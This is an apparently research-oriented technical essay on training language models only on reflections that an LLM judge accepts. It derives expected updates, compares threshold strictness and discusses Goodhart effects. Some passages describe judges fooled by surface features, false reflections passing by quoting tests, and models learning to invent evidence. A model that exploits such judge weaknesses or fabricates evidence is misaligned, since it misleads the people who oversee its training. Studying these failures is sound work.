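*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that judges ranked AI systems far more consistently when they compared answers than when they scored each one separately. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. A gate can run each comparison in both orders and accept a text only if it wins both times, but then the acceptance rate is no longer fixed.

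Pairwise comparisons may also be easier to exploit than absolute scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave weaker answers features that judges tend to like but that don't improve quality. This reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences and 9% of absolute scores. Pairwise choice therefore looks risky as the only gate on reflections, particularly since both reflections in a pair could be false.

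### Averaging repeated scores

A judge can give different verdicts on the same text, even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts and then repeated the run unchanged. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. This hardly matters for a leaderboard, because the changes mostly cancel out. But a gate acts on each verdict, so each change would put a different text into the training set.

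Averaging the scores from several calls to the judge reduces random error. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) uses eight calls, which cut the standard deviation by a factor of about 2.8 if the errors are independent. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that the judge makes every time, such as giving a high score to any reflection that cites passing tests.

Averaging scores can also change how strict a threshold is. Suppose a judge gives a borderline reflection a 4 on 60% of calls and a 3 on the rest. With one call and a threshold of 4, the reflection passes 60% of the time. With the average of eight calls and the same threshold, every call must return a 4, and the reflection passes less than 2% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 would let it pass about 83% of the time.

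Another method needs only one call. It averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that this works less well when the judge writes out its reasoning first, because by then nearly all the probability is often on one score. Repeated calls can mislead if they return stored copies of earlier responses. In Anand's study, 99.8% of them initially did, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

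A gate can instead require several different judges to agree, which is much stricter. In *Learning What to Fail On* (2026), one judge accepted 16,147 generated training examples, two together accepted 9,312, and three accepted 6,438. Accuracy on a test of sentence meaning rose only from 91.0% to 92.1%.

### Judging one step at a time

All the rules so far accept or reject a whole text. Step Rejection Fine-Tuning, by Slinko and colleagues, accepts or rejects each step of an agent's run separately. The model is trained to produce the steps that the critic labels good or merely unnecessary, but not those it labels harmful. The harmful steps stay in the text that the model reads, so it can learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it.

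One experiment isolated the critic's contribution by training models on the same 5,000 failed runs with and without the critic's labels. Models trained on every step solved 28.5% of the repair tasks, and models trained without the steps the critic labeled harmful solved 29.7%. The gain is small but consistent across several training runs.

The critic was a lenient gate. It marked 7.1% of the steps in failed runs as harmful, although a manual check had suggested that up to 24% were mistakes. About 40% of the steps it marked were not harmful according to the researchers' own labels. When the researchers also applied the critic to successful runs, the share of tasks solved fell from 32.2%, the method's best result, to 29.4%. One likely reason is that successful runs contain fewer real mistakes, so a larger share of the critic's rejections there would be wrong.

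A gate could also judge each sentence of a reflection separately. The Reflexion agent's note about the mug combined a useful location with irrelevant advice about the order of steps. Such a gate could keep the location and drop the advice.

### Requiring evidence before the judge can overrule

*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) limits when a judge can change a system's answer. The system has a set of retrieved documents and several candidate answers to a question, and the most common answer is the default. The judge's preferred answer replaces the default only if it appears word for word in the documents and the default doesn't. If neither appears, the system can use a newly derived answer only if that one appears in the documents.

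On 30 questions from HotpotQA, the judge alone got 10% right, while choosing the most common answer got 20%. With the evidence rule, the same judge and candidates got 26.7%. The system kept the default on 22 questions and never replaced a correct default with a wrong answer. The sample is very small, and the rule's lead over the most common answer is two questions. On a larger set of 300 questions, the rule got 17.3% right, the judge alone 15.7% and the most common answer 15.3%.

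The study tested choosing answers, not training on them. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on a reward that combined seven quality scores, it did no better than a model trained with ordinary GRPO, even though the reward set a minimum for logic and factual support. A step that scored below 0.5 on either received only the lower of those two scores.

For reflections, the natural default would be to reject, and the judge could accept only a reflection that quotes the record to support its claim. This would block reflections that contain invented test results. The false reflection about time zones could still get through by quoting the passing tests word for word, so the gate would also have to check which change came before those tests.

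## The expected update when only accepted reflections are trained on

Every rule in the previous section gives each reflection some probability of acceptance, and we can use those probabilities to work out which way training will move the model on average. The derivation holds for any kind of text, but most of the experiments that test it used gates on answers to mathematics, coding and maze problems.

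The derivation needs three quantities for each prompt:

- p(y) is the probability that the model writes reflection y.
- a(y) is the probability that the gate accepts y. It is 0 or 1 if the judge always gives the same verdict on y, and somewhere in between if the verdict varies. The average of a(y) over the model's reflections is the acceptance rate α.
- g(y) is the gradient of log p(y). It has one number for each parameter, which shows how fast the log-probability of y rises as that parameter rises. A training step on y moves the parameters a short way along g(y).

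### If the gate accepts everything

Suppose the gate accepts every reflection, and the model trains on each one with the same context in view as when it wrote it. The expected update is then the average of g over the model's own output. Writing ∇ for "the gradient of", and using the fact that ∇ log p is ∇p divided by p,

Σ p(y) g(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all possible reflections add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the pulls towards different reflections cancel out.

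Suppose the model can write only two reflections, a good one with probability 30% and a bad one with probability 70%. Its only parameter is the log-odds of writing the good one. For this parameter, g is 0.7 for the good reflection and −0.3 for the bad one. The bad reflection comes up more often, but each step on it moves the parameter less. Ten typical draws contain three good reflections and seven bad ones, so g sums to 3 × 0.7 − 7 × 0.3 = 0.

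A real batch will still move the parameters a little, because its mix of reflections differs from the average by chance. These movements have no consistent direction at the first step.

### What the gate adds

Now let the gate reject some reflections. If the training step adds up g over the accepted reflections and divides by the number generated, its expected value is

Σ p(y) a(y) g(y) = Σ a(y) ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ a(y) p(y) = ∇α.

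Filtered fine-tuning normally divides by the number of accepted reflections instead. This divides the expected update by α, changing it from ∇α to ∇α / α, the gradient of log α.

For a single prompt, both versions of the expected update point in the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest. The only property of a reflection that appears in the formula is a(y), so the model moves towards whatever the judge accepts, and a reflection's truth matters only to the extent that it changes a(y).

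The judge from the table in the first section accepts 90% of good reflections and 30% of bad ones. With this judge, the expected update per generated reflection in the two-reflection example is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.126. Dividing by the acceptance rate of 0.48 gives 0.2625 per accepted reflection.

That figure also equals the precision minus the original share of good reflections (56.25% − 30%). It is a selection differential, which is the average of a trait among accepted texts minus its average among all generated texts.

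A rejected reflection never enters the training set, but it still tends to lose probability as the accepted ones gain it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) also uses the rejected samples, by subtracting the average of g over all samples from its average over the successful ones. Since the average over all samples has an expected value of zero, this generally reduces the noise without changing the expected direction.

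The derivation treats the judge as fixed. If a model judges its own reflections, each update also changes the judge, but imitation training doesn't account for that change. In that case, the formula describes the expected update under the judge's current verdicts.

### How much weight each prompt gets

With more than one prompt, it matters whether the update follows the gradient of α or of log α. Davis and Recht (2025) worked this out for correct answers in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, and their result also applies to reflections if "accepted" replaces "correct". If a system samples on each prompt until it has a set number of accepted texts, then averages g over them, the expected update for that prompt is exactly the gradient of log α.

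Most systems instead generate a fixed number of texts, M, and skip the prompt if the gate accepts none. Davis and Recht show that this version climbs a slightly different function:

h(α) = log α + constant + the sum of (1 − α)^r / r over all r greater than M.

The extra sum shrinks as M grows. Differentiating h shows that the update multiplies ∇α by (1 − (1 − α)^M) / α. The numerator is the chance that the gate accepts at least one of the M texts.

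The table gives the weight on ∇α under several methods. The last column shows an idealised version of GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. Davis and Recht show that it approximately performs gradient ascent on the arcsine of √α.

| Acceptance rate | Divide by all texts | Divide by accepted, M = 4 | Divide by accepted, M = 16 | Sample until accepted | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
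| 1% | 1 | 3.9 | 14.9 | 100 | 10.1 |
| 5% | 1 | 3.7 | 11.2 | 20 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 4.6 |

With the full logarithm, a prompt with 5% acceptance gets a weight of 20, but that weight multiplies ∇α, which tends to be small when the judge gives nearly every reflection the same verdict. In the two-reflection example with a perfect judge, ∇α is 0.0475 whether 5% or 95% of the reflections are good. Dividing by the acceptance rate gives updates of 0.95 and 0.05 respectively, so the model learns mainly from the prompt where good reflections are rare.

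With few samples, much of that emphasis disappears. If the gate accepts 5% of reflections on a prompt, it rejects all four of four samples 81% of the time, and the prompt then contributes nothing to the update. A prompt on which the gate never accepts anything contributes nothing however many samples the system draws.

GRPO gives extra weight to prompts with very low or very high acceptance rates. At 95% acceptance, close to the rate in Minder and colleagues' trial, it weights a prompt more than four times as heavily as the logarithm does. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this emphasis on easy prompts contributes to the loss of variety that often follows GRPO training, but they leave the question to later work.

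Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain α. With a single prompt, all the functions rank models identically, and a flexible enough model could maximise all of them by always producing texts the judge accepts. But real training stops well short of that maximum, and the weights can affect how close it gets.

Tajwar and colleagues tested this with an image classifier whose initial success rate was low. Dividing by the total number of samples produced no meaningful improvement, even when that number was very large, while dividing by the number of successful samples came close to ordinary supervised training. They also trained a small language model on a fixed set of school mathematics problems. GRPO peaked after about 10 passes through the data, and their method overtook it after about 30.

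The method matched or beat GRPO for two larger models on four mathematics tests. In seven of the eight comparisons, the trained model was also more likely than the untrained one to get at least one correct answer in many tries. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an identity that helps explain this. The gradient of log α equals the gradient of the chance of at least one success in k tries, divided by k and summed over every k. The gradient of α is only the k = 1 term of that sum.

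These experiments used exact checks of correctness. When an LLM judge accepts few reflections on a prompt, good ones may be so rare that it accepted most of them by mistake. Giving that prompt extra weight would then amplify the judge's errors.

Uneven sampling can also change the direction of the update for a whole batch, since different prompts pull the parameters in different directions. *SERA* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) analysed the version of Tajwar and colleagues' method that subtracts the average. This version multiplies each prompt's gradient of log α by 1 − (1 − α)^(M − 1). With eight samples per prompt (M = 8), a prompt with 5% acceptance keeps 30% of its gradient and one with 50% acceptance keeps 99%.

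Their remedy is to sample more on the harder prompts. By their formula, 14 samples for the first prompt and 2 for the second would let each keep about half. They tested the idea on image classification, where they could calculate the exact gradient. The cosine similarity between the sampled and exact gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, averaged 0.63 with their allocation and 0.43 with equal sampling.

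### Details of averaging that change the result

Many systems pool accepted reflections across prompts instead of averaging within each prompt. For example, a team might generate four reflections per prompt, put all the accepted ones into one file and train on it in random order. Prompts with more accepted reflections then make up more of the file. In a large dataset, the expected update is approximately the sum of ∇α over all prompts, divided by the sum of α.

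Every prompt's ∇α is now divided by the same overall acceptance rate, so a prompt with 5% acceptance gets no extra weight per unit of ∇α. The logarithm applies only to that overall rate. To get the per-prompt version, a team has to average within each prompt first or keep sampling until every prompt has the same number of accepted reflections.

Some training software averages the loss over the tokens of each text before averaging over texts, which divides g(y) by the length of y. Because reflections differ in length, the expected update is then no longer zero when the gate accepts everything. It is the gradient of the average of 1/length, which favours short reflections. A team could mistake this for the judge's preference. Light and colleagues largely avoid the problem by averaging over all the tokens in the batch together.

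### Reflections written with context that training removes

Models often write reflections using extra context that they won't have later, such as a failed attempt or a constitution. If the training text leaves this context out, the model learns to produce the reflection without it. The probabilities in g(y) are then those of the model without the context, while the reflections are sampled from the model with it, so the average of g over all reflections is no longer zero.

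The expected update from the accepted reflections is

mean of a(y) g(y) / α = mean of g(y) + Cov(a, g) / α.

All averages here are over the reflections written with the extra context. The covariance, Cov(a, g), measures how acceptance and g vary together. It is defined as the mean of a × g minus α times the mean of g, and the equation follows from this definition.

The mean of g is the effect of distillation, which means training a model to imitate a better-informed or stronger one. This effect remains when the gate accepts every reflection. The gate adds only the covariance term, which is the effect of selection and disappears if the gate accepts everything or accepts at random.

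Suppose a model writes good comments on a document 60% of the time with a constitution in view and 30% of the time without it. The same judge as before accepts 90% of the good comments and 30% of the bad ones. The update for the single parameter then works out as follows:

- Distillation contributes 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.30.
- The acceptance rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, and the precision is 0.54 / 0.66, or about 82%.
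- The total update is 0.82 − 0.30 = 0.52, so selection contributes about 0.22.

More than half of the update would happen without the judge. Comparing the trained model only with the untrained one would attribute all of it to the judge. A better baseline would be a second copy trained on reflections accepted at random, at the same 66% rate. That copy would get the same amount of data and the same distillation, but no selection by the judge.

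Minder and colleagues trained models on reflections written with a constitution in view, inserting each reflection into the document it commented on. If they had filtered every reflection at the trial's acceptance rate of 95.4%, the share of reflections with any particular feature could have changed by at most 4.6 percentage points. Almost all of what the models learned from the reflections must therefore have come from distillation.

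*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* instead removes context from attempts, by training the model to imitate successful second attempts without the reflection that guided them. The paper notes that this data is off-policy, meaning it doesn't come from the distribution the model is being trained to produce. Such data can make training unstable, so the method uses the same safeguards here as in its reinforcement learning, such as limits on the size of updates.

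Light and colleagues suggest that this mismatch partly explains why their adaptation of the method solved fewer repair tasks than their own method did. Their own method keeps the record of the attempt in the model's context when training on a reflection, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

Removing the record from the training text can also teach a model to invent evidence. A reflection might correctly state that two tests failed after the timestamps were converted. Without the record, the model learns to make such statements without having seen any tests. A judge with access to the record would rightly approve the reflection, and a gate that favours specific evidence could strengthen the habit. To prevent this, the training text needs to include whatever the reflection cites.

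### Sampling settings can move the model too

The zero average update also depends on sampling directly from the model's own probabilities. Many systems sample at a temperature T other than 1, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. Temperatures below 1 favour likely tokens, and temperatures above 1 give unlikely ones a better chance. Systems may also truncate the distribution, which removes the least likely tokens. With either change, the average update from training on every sample is no longer zero.

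The effect can be large. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, trained models on their own unchecked solutions to programming problems. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's success rate on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. When they sampled at temperature 2 without truncation, about 62% of the training samples contained no usable code, but the model still reached 48.1%.

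Zhang and colleagues split the training loss into three terms. The first comes from truncation and disappears without it. The second has a factor of 1 − T, where T is the temperature, so it disappears at T = 1. The third keeps the trained model close to the distribution that produced the samples, and its gradient is zero if the model already matches that distribution. At T = 1 with no truncation, the expected first update is therefore zero, which agrees with the calculation above.

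Light and colleagues succeeded with unfiltered reflections, which they sampled at a temperature of 0.9, discarding any that reached the length limit. Both choices would have given the first update a direction, but their experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from them.

### From the first step to many passes

The identities are exact only at the first step, when the model being trained is still the one that wrote the reflections. After that, a fixed training set contains reflections written by an older version of the model. In the two-reflection example without extra context, 56.25% of the accepted reflections are good throughout training. If the model now writes good reflections with probability s, the average of g over the accepted set is 0.5625 − s.

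| Share of good reflections the model now writes | Update from the original accepted set | Update from newly sampled and judged reflections |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 56.25% | 0 | 0.23 |

Learning on the original set slows and stops when the model's output matches the accepted reflections, while training on new reflections at every step continues to increase log α. Practical optimisers add further differences because they rescale gradients, limit their size and carry over momentum from earlier steps.

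If the accepted set is large and the model flexible enough, many passes lead to the distribution

p(y) a(y) / α,

where p is the original model's probability. Each reflection keeps its old probability multiplied by its chance of acceptance, and dividing by α makes the total 1 again. A small accepted set may instead lead the model to memorise the particular texts in it.

If the gate always gives the same verdict on the same text, the target of training on accepted reflections is the model's original distribution restricted to accepted texts. Rejected texts have zero probability, and accepted ones keep their relative probabilities, so if one accepted reflection was originally twice as likely as another, it remains twice as likely. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses this distribution as the target for training a model to write correct proofs.

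This distribution is the closest to the original model of all those that contain only accepted texts, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same text. Every accepted text is now 1/α times as likely, so the divergence is −log α. It is about 0.05 when the gate accepts 95% of reflections and 3.0 when it accepts 5%.

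### The same result as maximising a reward

Reinforcement learning often starts from a different goal, which is to earn a high average reward without moving too far from the original model. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, write this as maximising

average reward − β × KL divergence from the original model,

where β sets the cost of moving away. The solution multiplies each text's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the total to 1.

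Accepted texts follow the distribution that maximises the objective above when reward/β equals log a(y), the log of the acceptance probability, so filtered fine-tuning leads to the same solution for that reward. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a general family of acceptance rules called GRAFT. Its experiments are mostly on image and molecule generators, but the proof applies to any kind of output.

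In the two-reflection example, the log of the acceptance probability is −0.11 for the good reflection and −1.20 for the bad one. The difference is log 3, so the gate triples the odds of the good reflection from 3:7 to 9:7, which gives the 56.25% found above. A gate that accepts everything gives every text a reward of log 1 = 0 and leaves the distribution unchanged.

The same reasoning gives the implicit reward for other acceptance rules. When a gate keeps the best of eight reflections, a reflection passes only if the other seven score lower. One that outscores 90% of the model's output passes 48% of the time, and one that outscores half of it passes less than 1% of the time. The average reflection therefore gets a heavy penalty, even if its content is sound.

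Anil and colleagues also describe a rule that accepts only one copy of each distinct output. They used it to keep a molecule generator from repeating itself. If a valid output appears five times in a batch, each copy has a one-in-five chance of acceptance, so the implicit reward is higher for rarer outputs. A team could use this rule on reflections to stop one common lesson from dominating the training set, if it could recognise the same lesson in different words.

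They also note that a gate can reproduce a chosen reward exactly by accepting each text with probability exp((reward − highest possible reward)/β). With β = 1 and a judge's scores from 1 to 5 as the reward, a reflection that scores 5 always passes, one that scores 4 passes 37% of the time, and one that scores 3 passes 14% of the time. This keeps more of the judge's information than a cut-off does, but it also accepts some low-scoring reflections.

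Two training methods with the same target can still produce different models. Kruszewski and colleagues show that reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward and a KL penalty has a target that approaches the restricted distribution as β approaches zero. This method measures the distance from the model to the target, so it penalizes the model heavily for writing unacceptable texts and only lightly for ignoring some of the acceptable ones. Filtered fine-tuning measures the distance from the target to the model, which reverses those penalties. If a model can't match the target exactly, filtered fine-tuning should therefore preserve more of the variety among accepted reflections but sometimes produce ones that the gate would reject.

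## How a looser or stricter threshold changes the update

A stricter threshold raises the average score of the accepted reflections and lets training move the model further from its starting point, but it leaves fewer texts to learn from, which makes the update noisier. It can also change which trait the training favours, and that depends on the particular judge. The figures below for the other effects are calculated from a simple statistical model, not measured.

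### How much better the accepted reflections are

Suppose that a trait of the reflections, such as how accurately they diagnose an error, and the judge's score follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The gate accepts every reflection above a fixed score. On average, the accepted reflections then exceed the whole batch on that trait by

ρ × σ × i(α),

where σ is the trait's standard deviation. The last factor, i(α), is the selection intensity: the height of the standard normal curve at the threshold, divided by the acceptance rate. Animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much a herd will improve if only the best animals reproduce. In Groen Kennisnet's *Selection response*, a page on breeding from a Dutch agricultural knowledge site, the accuracy of the breeder's estimate takes the place of the judge's correlation.

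| Acceptance rate | Selection intensity, i | i × α |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.03 |

Groen Kennisnet's *Appendix* lists the selection intensity, i, for acceptance rates up to 50%. For higher rates, its rule is to multiply i for the rejected share by the ratio of rejected to accepted. At 90% acceptance, i is therefore 1.755 × 10/90, or about 0.20.

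Stricter thresholds bring quickly diminishing returns. Lowering acceptance from 50% to 10% discards four-fifths of the previously accepted texts and slightly more than doubles i. Lowering it from 10% to 1% discards nine-tenths of the remainder and raises i by only half. A better judge can produce the same gain while rejecting fewer texts. At a correlation of 0.27, which GPT-5 achieved among answers to the same prompt in Landesberg's data, a judge has to reject 90% of texts to raise the trait by 0.47 standard deviations. At GPT-5's overall correlation, which was also 0.47, rejecting 62% produces the same increase.

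A threshold that looks strict may select only weakly. Minder and colleagues' rule accepted 95.4% of the chosen model's reflections in their trial, for a selection intensity of about 0.10. Even a judge whose scores tracked quality perfectly would have raised the average by only a tenth of a standard deviation. *DKL* kept only question-answer pairs that the judge scored 10 out of 10, but most pairs got full marks, so the selection intensity was only about 0.44 for one book and 0.52 for the other. The filter removed about 71% of the pairs that human reviewers had called ill-formed. Since no score is higher than 10, removing more of them would have required a different prompt or judge.

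The last column of the table applies when a team makes one pass over the accepted texts and takes an equal-sized step for each. The total movement is then roughly proportional to i × α, which is largest at 50% acceptance and is the same at 10% and 90%. A gate that accepts 90% produces nine times as many steps as one that accepts 10%, but most of them cancel out. A team comparing two thresholds should therefore decide whether to hold the number of passes or the number of training steps constant, because the choice can change which threshold seems to have the larger effect.

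### How far the model can move

If the gate is deterministic, training for many passes on a large accepted set moves the model towards a distribution whose KL divergence from the original is ln(1/α), where α is the acceptance rate. This divergence is 0.05 nats at 95% acceptance, 0.69 at 50% and 2.30 at 10%. Each halving of the acceptance rate adds 0.69 nats.

If the judge's verdicts on the same reflection can vary, log(1/α) is only an upper limit on the divergence. The judge in the first section's table accepts 48% of reflections, which gives a limit of 0.73. But if it has a 90% chance of accepting each good reflection and a 30% chance of accepting each bad one, the divergence is only 0.15.

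An acceptance rate of α also limits growth in the share of any one kind of reflection to a factor of 1/α. If one reflection in 10,000 contains a harmful rule, a gate that accepts 10% can raise that to at most one in 1,000, even if the judge accepts every reflection containing the rule. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses the same idea as quantilization, which means choosing at random from the top fraction of a trusted set of options. This offers some safety without requiring trust in every option. But adjusting the strictness is risky, because tightening it can seem to improve results while adding risk, until the method fails, possibly suddenly.

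This guarantee covers one round of filtering. If the model then generates new reflections and the gate filters those, the factors multiply.

Accepting the best of several texts moves the model less than a fixed threshold with the same acceptance rate. According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), the best of n diverges from the original distribution by at most log n − (n − 1)/n. For the best of eight, that is at most 1.20 nats, compared with 2.08 nats for a fixed threshold that accepts one text in eight. The best-of-eight rule excludes less of the original distribution because it sometimes accepts a mediocre text when the other seven are worse.

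In the normal model, choosing the best of eight texts raises the average score by 1.42 standard deviations. To match that, a fixed threshold has to reject about 81% of texts, which produces a divergence of 1.65 nats. Best-of-eight achieves the same improvement with less divergence, but it generates more texts for each one it accepts.

### Fewer texts, more noise

An average over fewer texts is less reliable. Suppose a team generates n independent reflections, of which the gate accepts αn, and the judge's score correlates only weakly with the trait of interest. The expected update along that trait is proportional to ρ × i(α), and the random error shrinks in proportion to √(αn). The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

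ρ × √n × (height of the normal curve at the threshold) / √α.

This ratio is highest when the gate accepts about 27% of the reflections. A stricter gate accepts better reflections but too few of them, and a looser one accepts many that differ little from the average.

The best acceptance rate changes if training also uses the rejected texts. In many forms of reinforcement learning, an accepted text gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0, and the method subtracts the average reward from each. Training then pushes the model away from rejected texts. The formula's denominator becomes √(α(1 − α)), and the peak moves to 50%.

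| Acceptance rate | Train on accepted texts only | Use rejected texts too |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 27% | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Multiplying these numbers by ρ√n gives the signal-to-noise ratio. With 1,000 reflections and a correlation of 0.3, filtered fine-tuning has a ratio of 6.0 at 27% acceptance but only 1.0 at 95%. To reach 6.0 at 95% acceptance, the team would have to generate about 36 times as many reflections. It could also use the rejected reflections, which would raise the ratio at 95% acceptance as much as generating 20 times as many.

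The peak at 27% is quite flat. Any acceptance rate between 16% and 41% comes within 5% of the maximum, so a team gains little by tuning the threshold within that range. Noise also matters less with more data. Minder and colleagues' model wrote 51.4 million reflections, and with that many texts even a very lenient gate would produce a clear signal, though the update would be limited mainly by the gate's small selection intensity.

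Test makers have long compared the top 27% of scorers with the bottom 27% to find out whether a question distinguishes strong students from weak ones. That share makes the comparison most precise when scores are normally distributed and correlate only weakly with the answers. Feldt (1963) found in *Note on use of extreme criterion groups in item discrimination analysis* that the best share falls to 20% at a correlation of 0.4, although 27% remains highly efficient. Cureton derived a best share of 33% for scores spread evenly over a range.

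These test makers use both ends of the distribution, whereas filtered fine-tuning uses only the top. The best cutoff is the same for both when the judge's scores correlate weakly with the trait. When the correlation is strong, the accepted texts also vary less on the trait, which favours stricter gates. With a perfect judge, the best acceptance rate for a single trait is about 14%.

Judges' scores are rarely normally distributed, since they tend to bunch at a few values. In *Using the Extreme Groups Strategy When Measures Are Not Normally Distributed*, Fowler simulated nine distribution shapes and found roughly the same optimum for all but the uniform one. For some shapes, the curve was so flat that the maximum was hard to locate.

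All of this assumes a fixed number of generated reflections. If the team can easily generate more but can train on only a limited number, the signal-to-noise ratio rises with i, so under this model a stricter threshold is always better. In practice, strictness is limited because the team must generate 1/α reflections for each one it accepts, and because the judge may give its highest scores for the wrong qualities.

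For reinforcement learning, *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives four measures of how much a model can learn from a group of attempts with pass-or-fail rewards. One is the chance that the group contains both a pass and a failure, and another is the number of ways to pair a pass with a failure. All four are highest when half the attempts pass. With eight attempts, the chance of a mixed group is 99% at a 50% pass rate and 34% at a 95% pass rate. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the variance of the reward, which is p(1 − p) for a pass rate of p. Both papers address which tasks to train on and assume that the verdicts are correct. A judge's threshold that accepts half of all reflections could still separate them by the wrong trait.

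### When a stricter threshold rewards something else

In the normal model, tightening the threshold never reverses the direction of the update, because the relationship between score and trait is the same at every level. A real judge might detect broken texts reliably but respond mainly to polish among the readable ones. Here is an invented batch of 100 reflections from such a case:

| Kind of reflection | Number | Correct | Judge's score |
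|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off or garbled | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Plain | 60 | 42 | 6 |
| Polished | 20 | 6 | 9 |

In the whole batch, 48% of the reflections are correct. With a threshold of 5, the gate rejects only the broken ones, and 48 of the 80 it accepts are correct (60%). With a threshold of 8, it accepts only the 20 polished ones, and 6 of them are correct (30%). The selection differential for correctness is +12 percentage points at the loose threshold and −18 at the strict one. Although the judge and the batch are the same, training would therefore make the model more accurate with the loose threshold and less accurate with the strict one.

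A routine check of the judge could miss this problem, because scores correlate positively with correctness over the whole batch, at about 0.25. The reversal shows up only if someone checks a sample of the reflections that score above each candidate threshold.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes when stricter selection stops helping, using a model in which a score is the sum of true value and an independent error. If large errors are rare enough, as with normally distributed errors, raising the threshold keeps increasing the expected true value of what passes. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that extreme ones are fairly common, and their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the expected true value rises at first and then falls back to the unfiltered average. This happens because nearly every very high score is due to error.

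A review attached to the post calls the independence assumption implausible, because a measure usually fails by behaving differently in unusual cases. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. For normal distributions, they find that each extra point on a high threshold adds about

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

points of true value, where a is the variance of the true value, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. With equal variances and no covariance, half of each extra point is real. The expected value keeps rising as long as the true value varies more than the error.

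The heavy-tailed example is much worse. Large errors tend to occur where the true value is low, so as the threshold rises, the expected value of what passes falls towards zero, the lowest possible value. For a very high threshold m, it is proportional to 1/m^(k − 1), where k describes the error's tail. If k is 3, doubling the threshold cuts the expected value to a quarter.

These limits apply to scores with no maximum, so they don't carry over directly to a judge that scores from 1 to 5. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) also reports that open reward models appear to be light-tailed. But the invented batch's direction reverses even without unlimited scores or heavy tails, because the judge's errors depend on the kind of reflection.

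A strict gate can reduce variety even when the judge measures quality well. *SPARQ* (2025), a study of generated problems for training reasoning models, compared ways of filtering the same data. It found that filtering for quality helped on problems similar to the training data, filtering for diversity helped on unfamiliar ones, and filtering for both worked best.

### A single threshold removes the hard prompts first

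Reflections on hard tasks tend to get lower scores, so a threshold also affects which tasks the model learns from. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of easy, medium and hard prompts. The judge's scores average 8 on easy prompts, 7 on medium ones and 6 on hard ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for each prompt. The model writes eight reflections per prompt, and the team pools all the reflections the gate accepts. The last two columns show the share of hard prompts with no accepted reflections and the hard prompts' share of the total expected movement.

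| Threshold | Easy accepted | Medium accepted | Hard accepted | Hard prompts with none | Hard prompts' share of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.9% | 98% | 84% | 0% | 81% |
| 6 | 98% | 84% | 50% | 0.4% | 57% |
| 7 | 84% | 50% | 16% | 25% | 27% |
| 8 | 50% | 16% | 2% | 83% | 8% |
| 9 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% | 99% | 1% |

At a threshold of 5, easy prompts supply the largest share of the accepted texts but barely affect the direction of training, because the gate accepts nearly everything the model writes about them and the training steps cancel out. Most of the learning comes from the hard prompts, where the gate rejects the worst sixth of the reflections. At a threshold of 9, hard prompts have almost disappeared from the accepted texts, and the model learns mainly how to write excellent reflections about easy tasks. The last column assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all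 three kinds of prompt. If the judge makes more mistakes on hard tasks, a loose threshold makes the model learn most from the tasks that are judged least accurately.

The problem would be worse with scores like those in Landesberg's data, where differences between prompts accounted for about 74% of the variation. In the normal model, if a single threshold accepts 10% of such texts overall, the accepted texts score on average 0.9 standard deviations above the mean for their own prompts. Accepting the top 10% for each prompt increases that average to 1.75.

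### Experiments that varied a threshold

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied a judge's threshold on reflections and trained a model on each resulting set. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) is the closest in subject. It concerns passages where a model pauses to confirm something it already had right. These often start with a word like "Wait", to which the model gave a low probability. The researchers blocked these words when their probability was below a threshold, and 0.3 worked best in the version that involved training. This filter uses the model's own probabilities, though, and is meant to shorten the reasoning.

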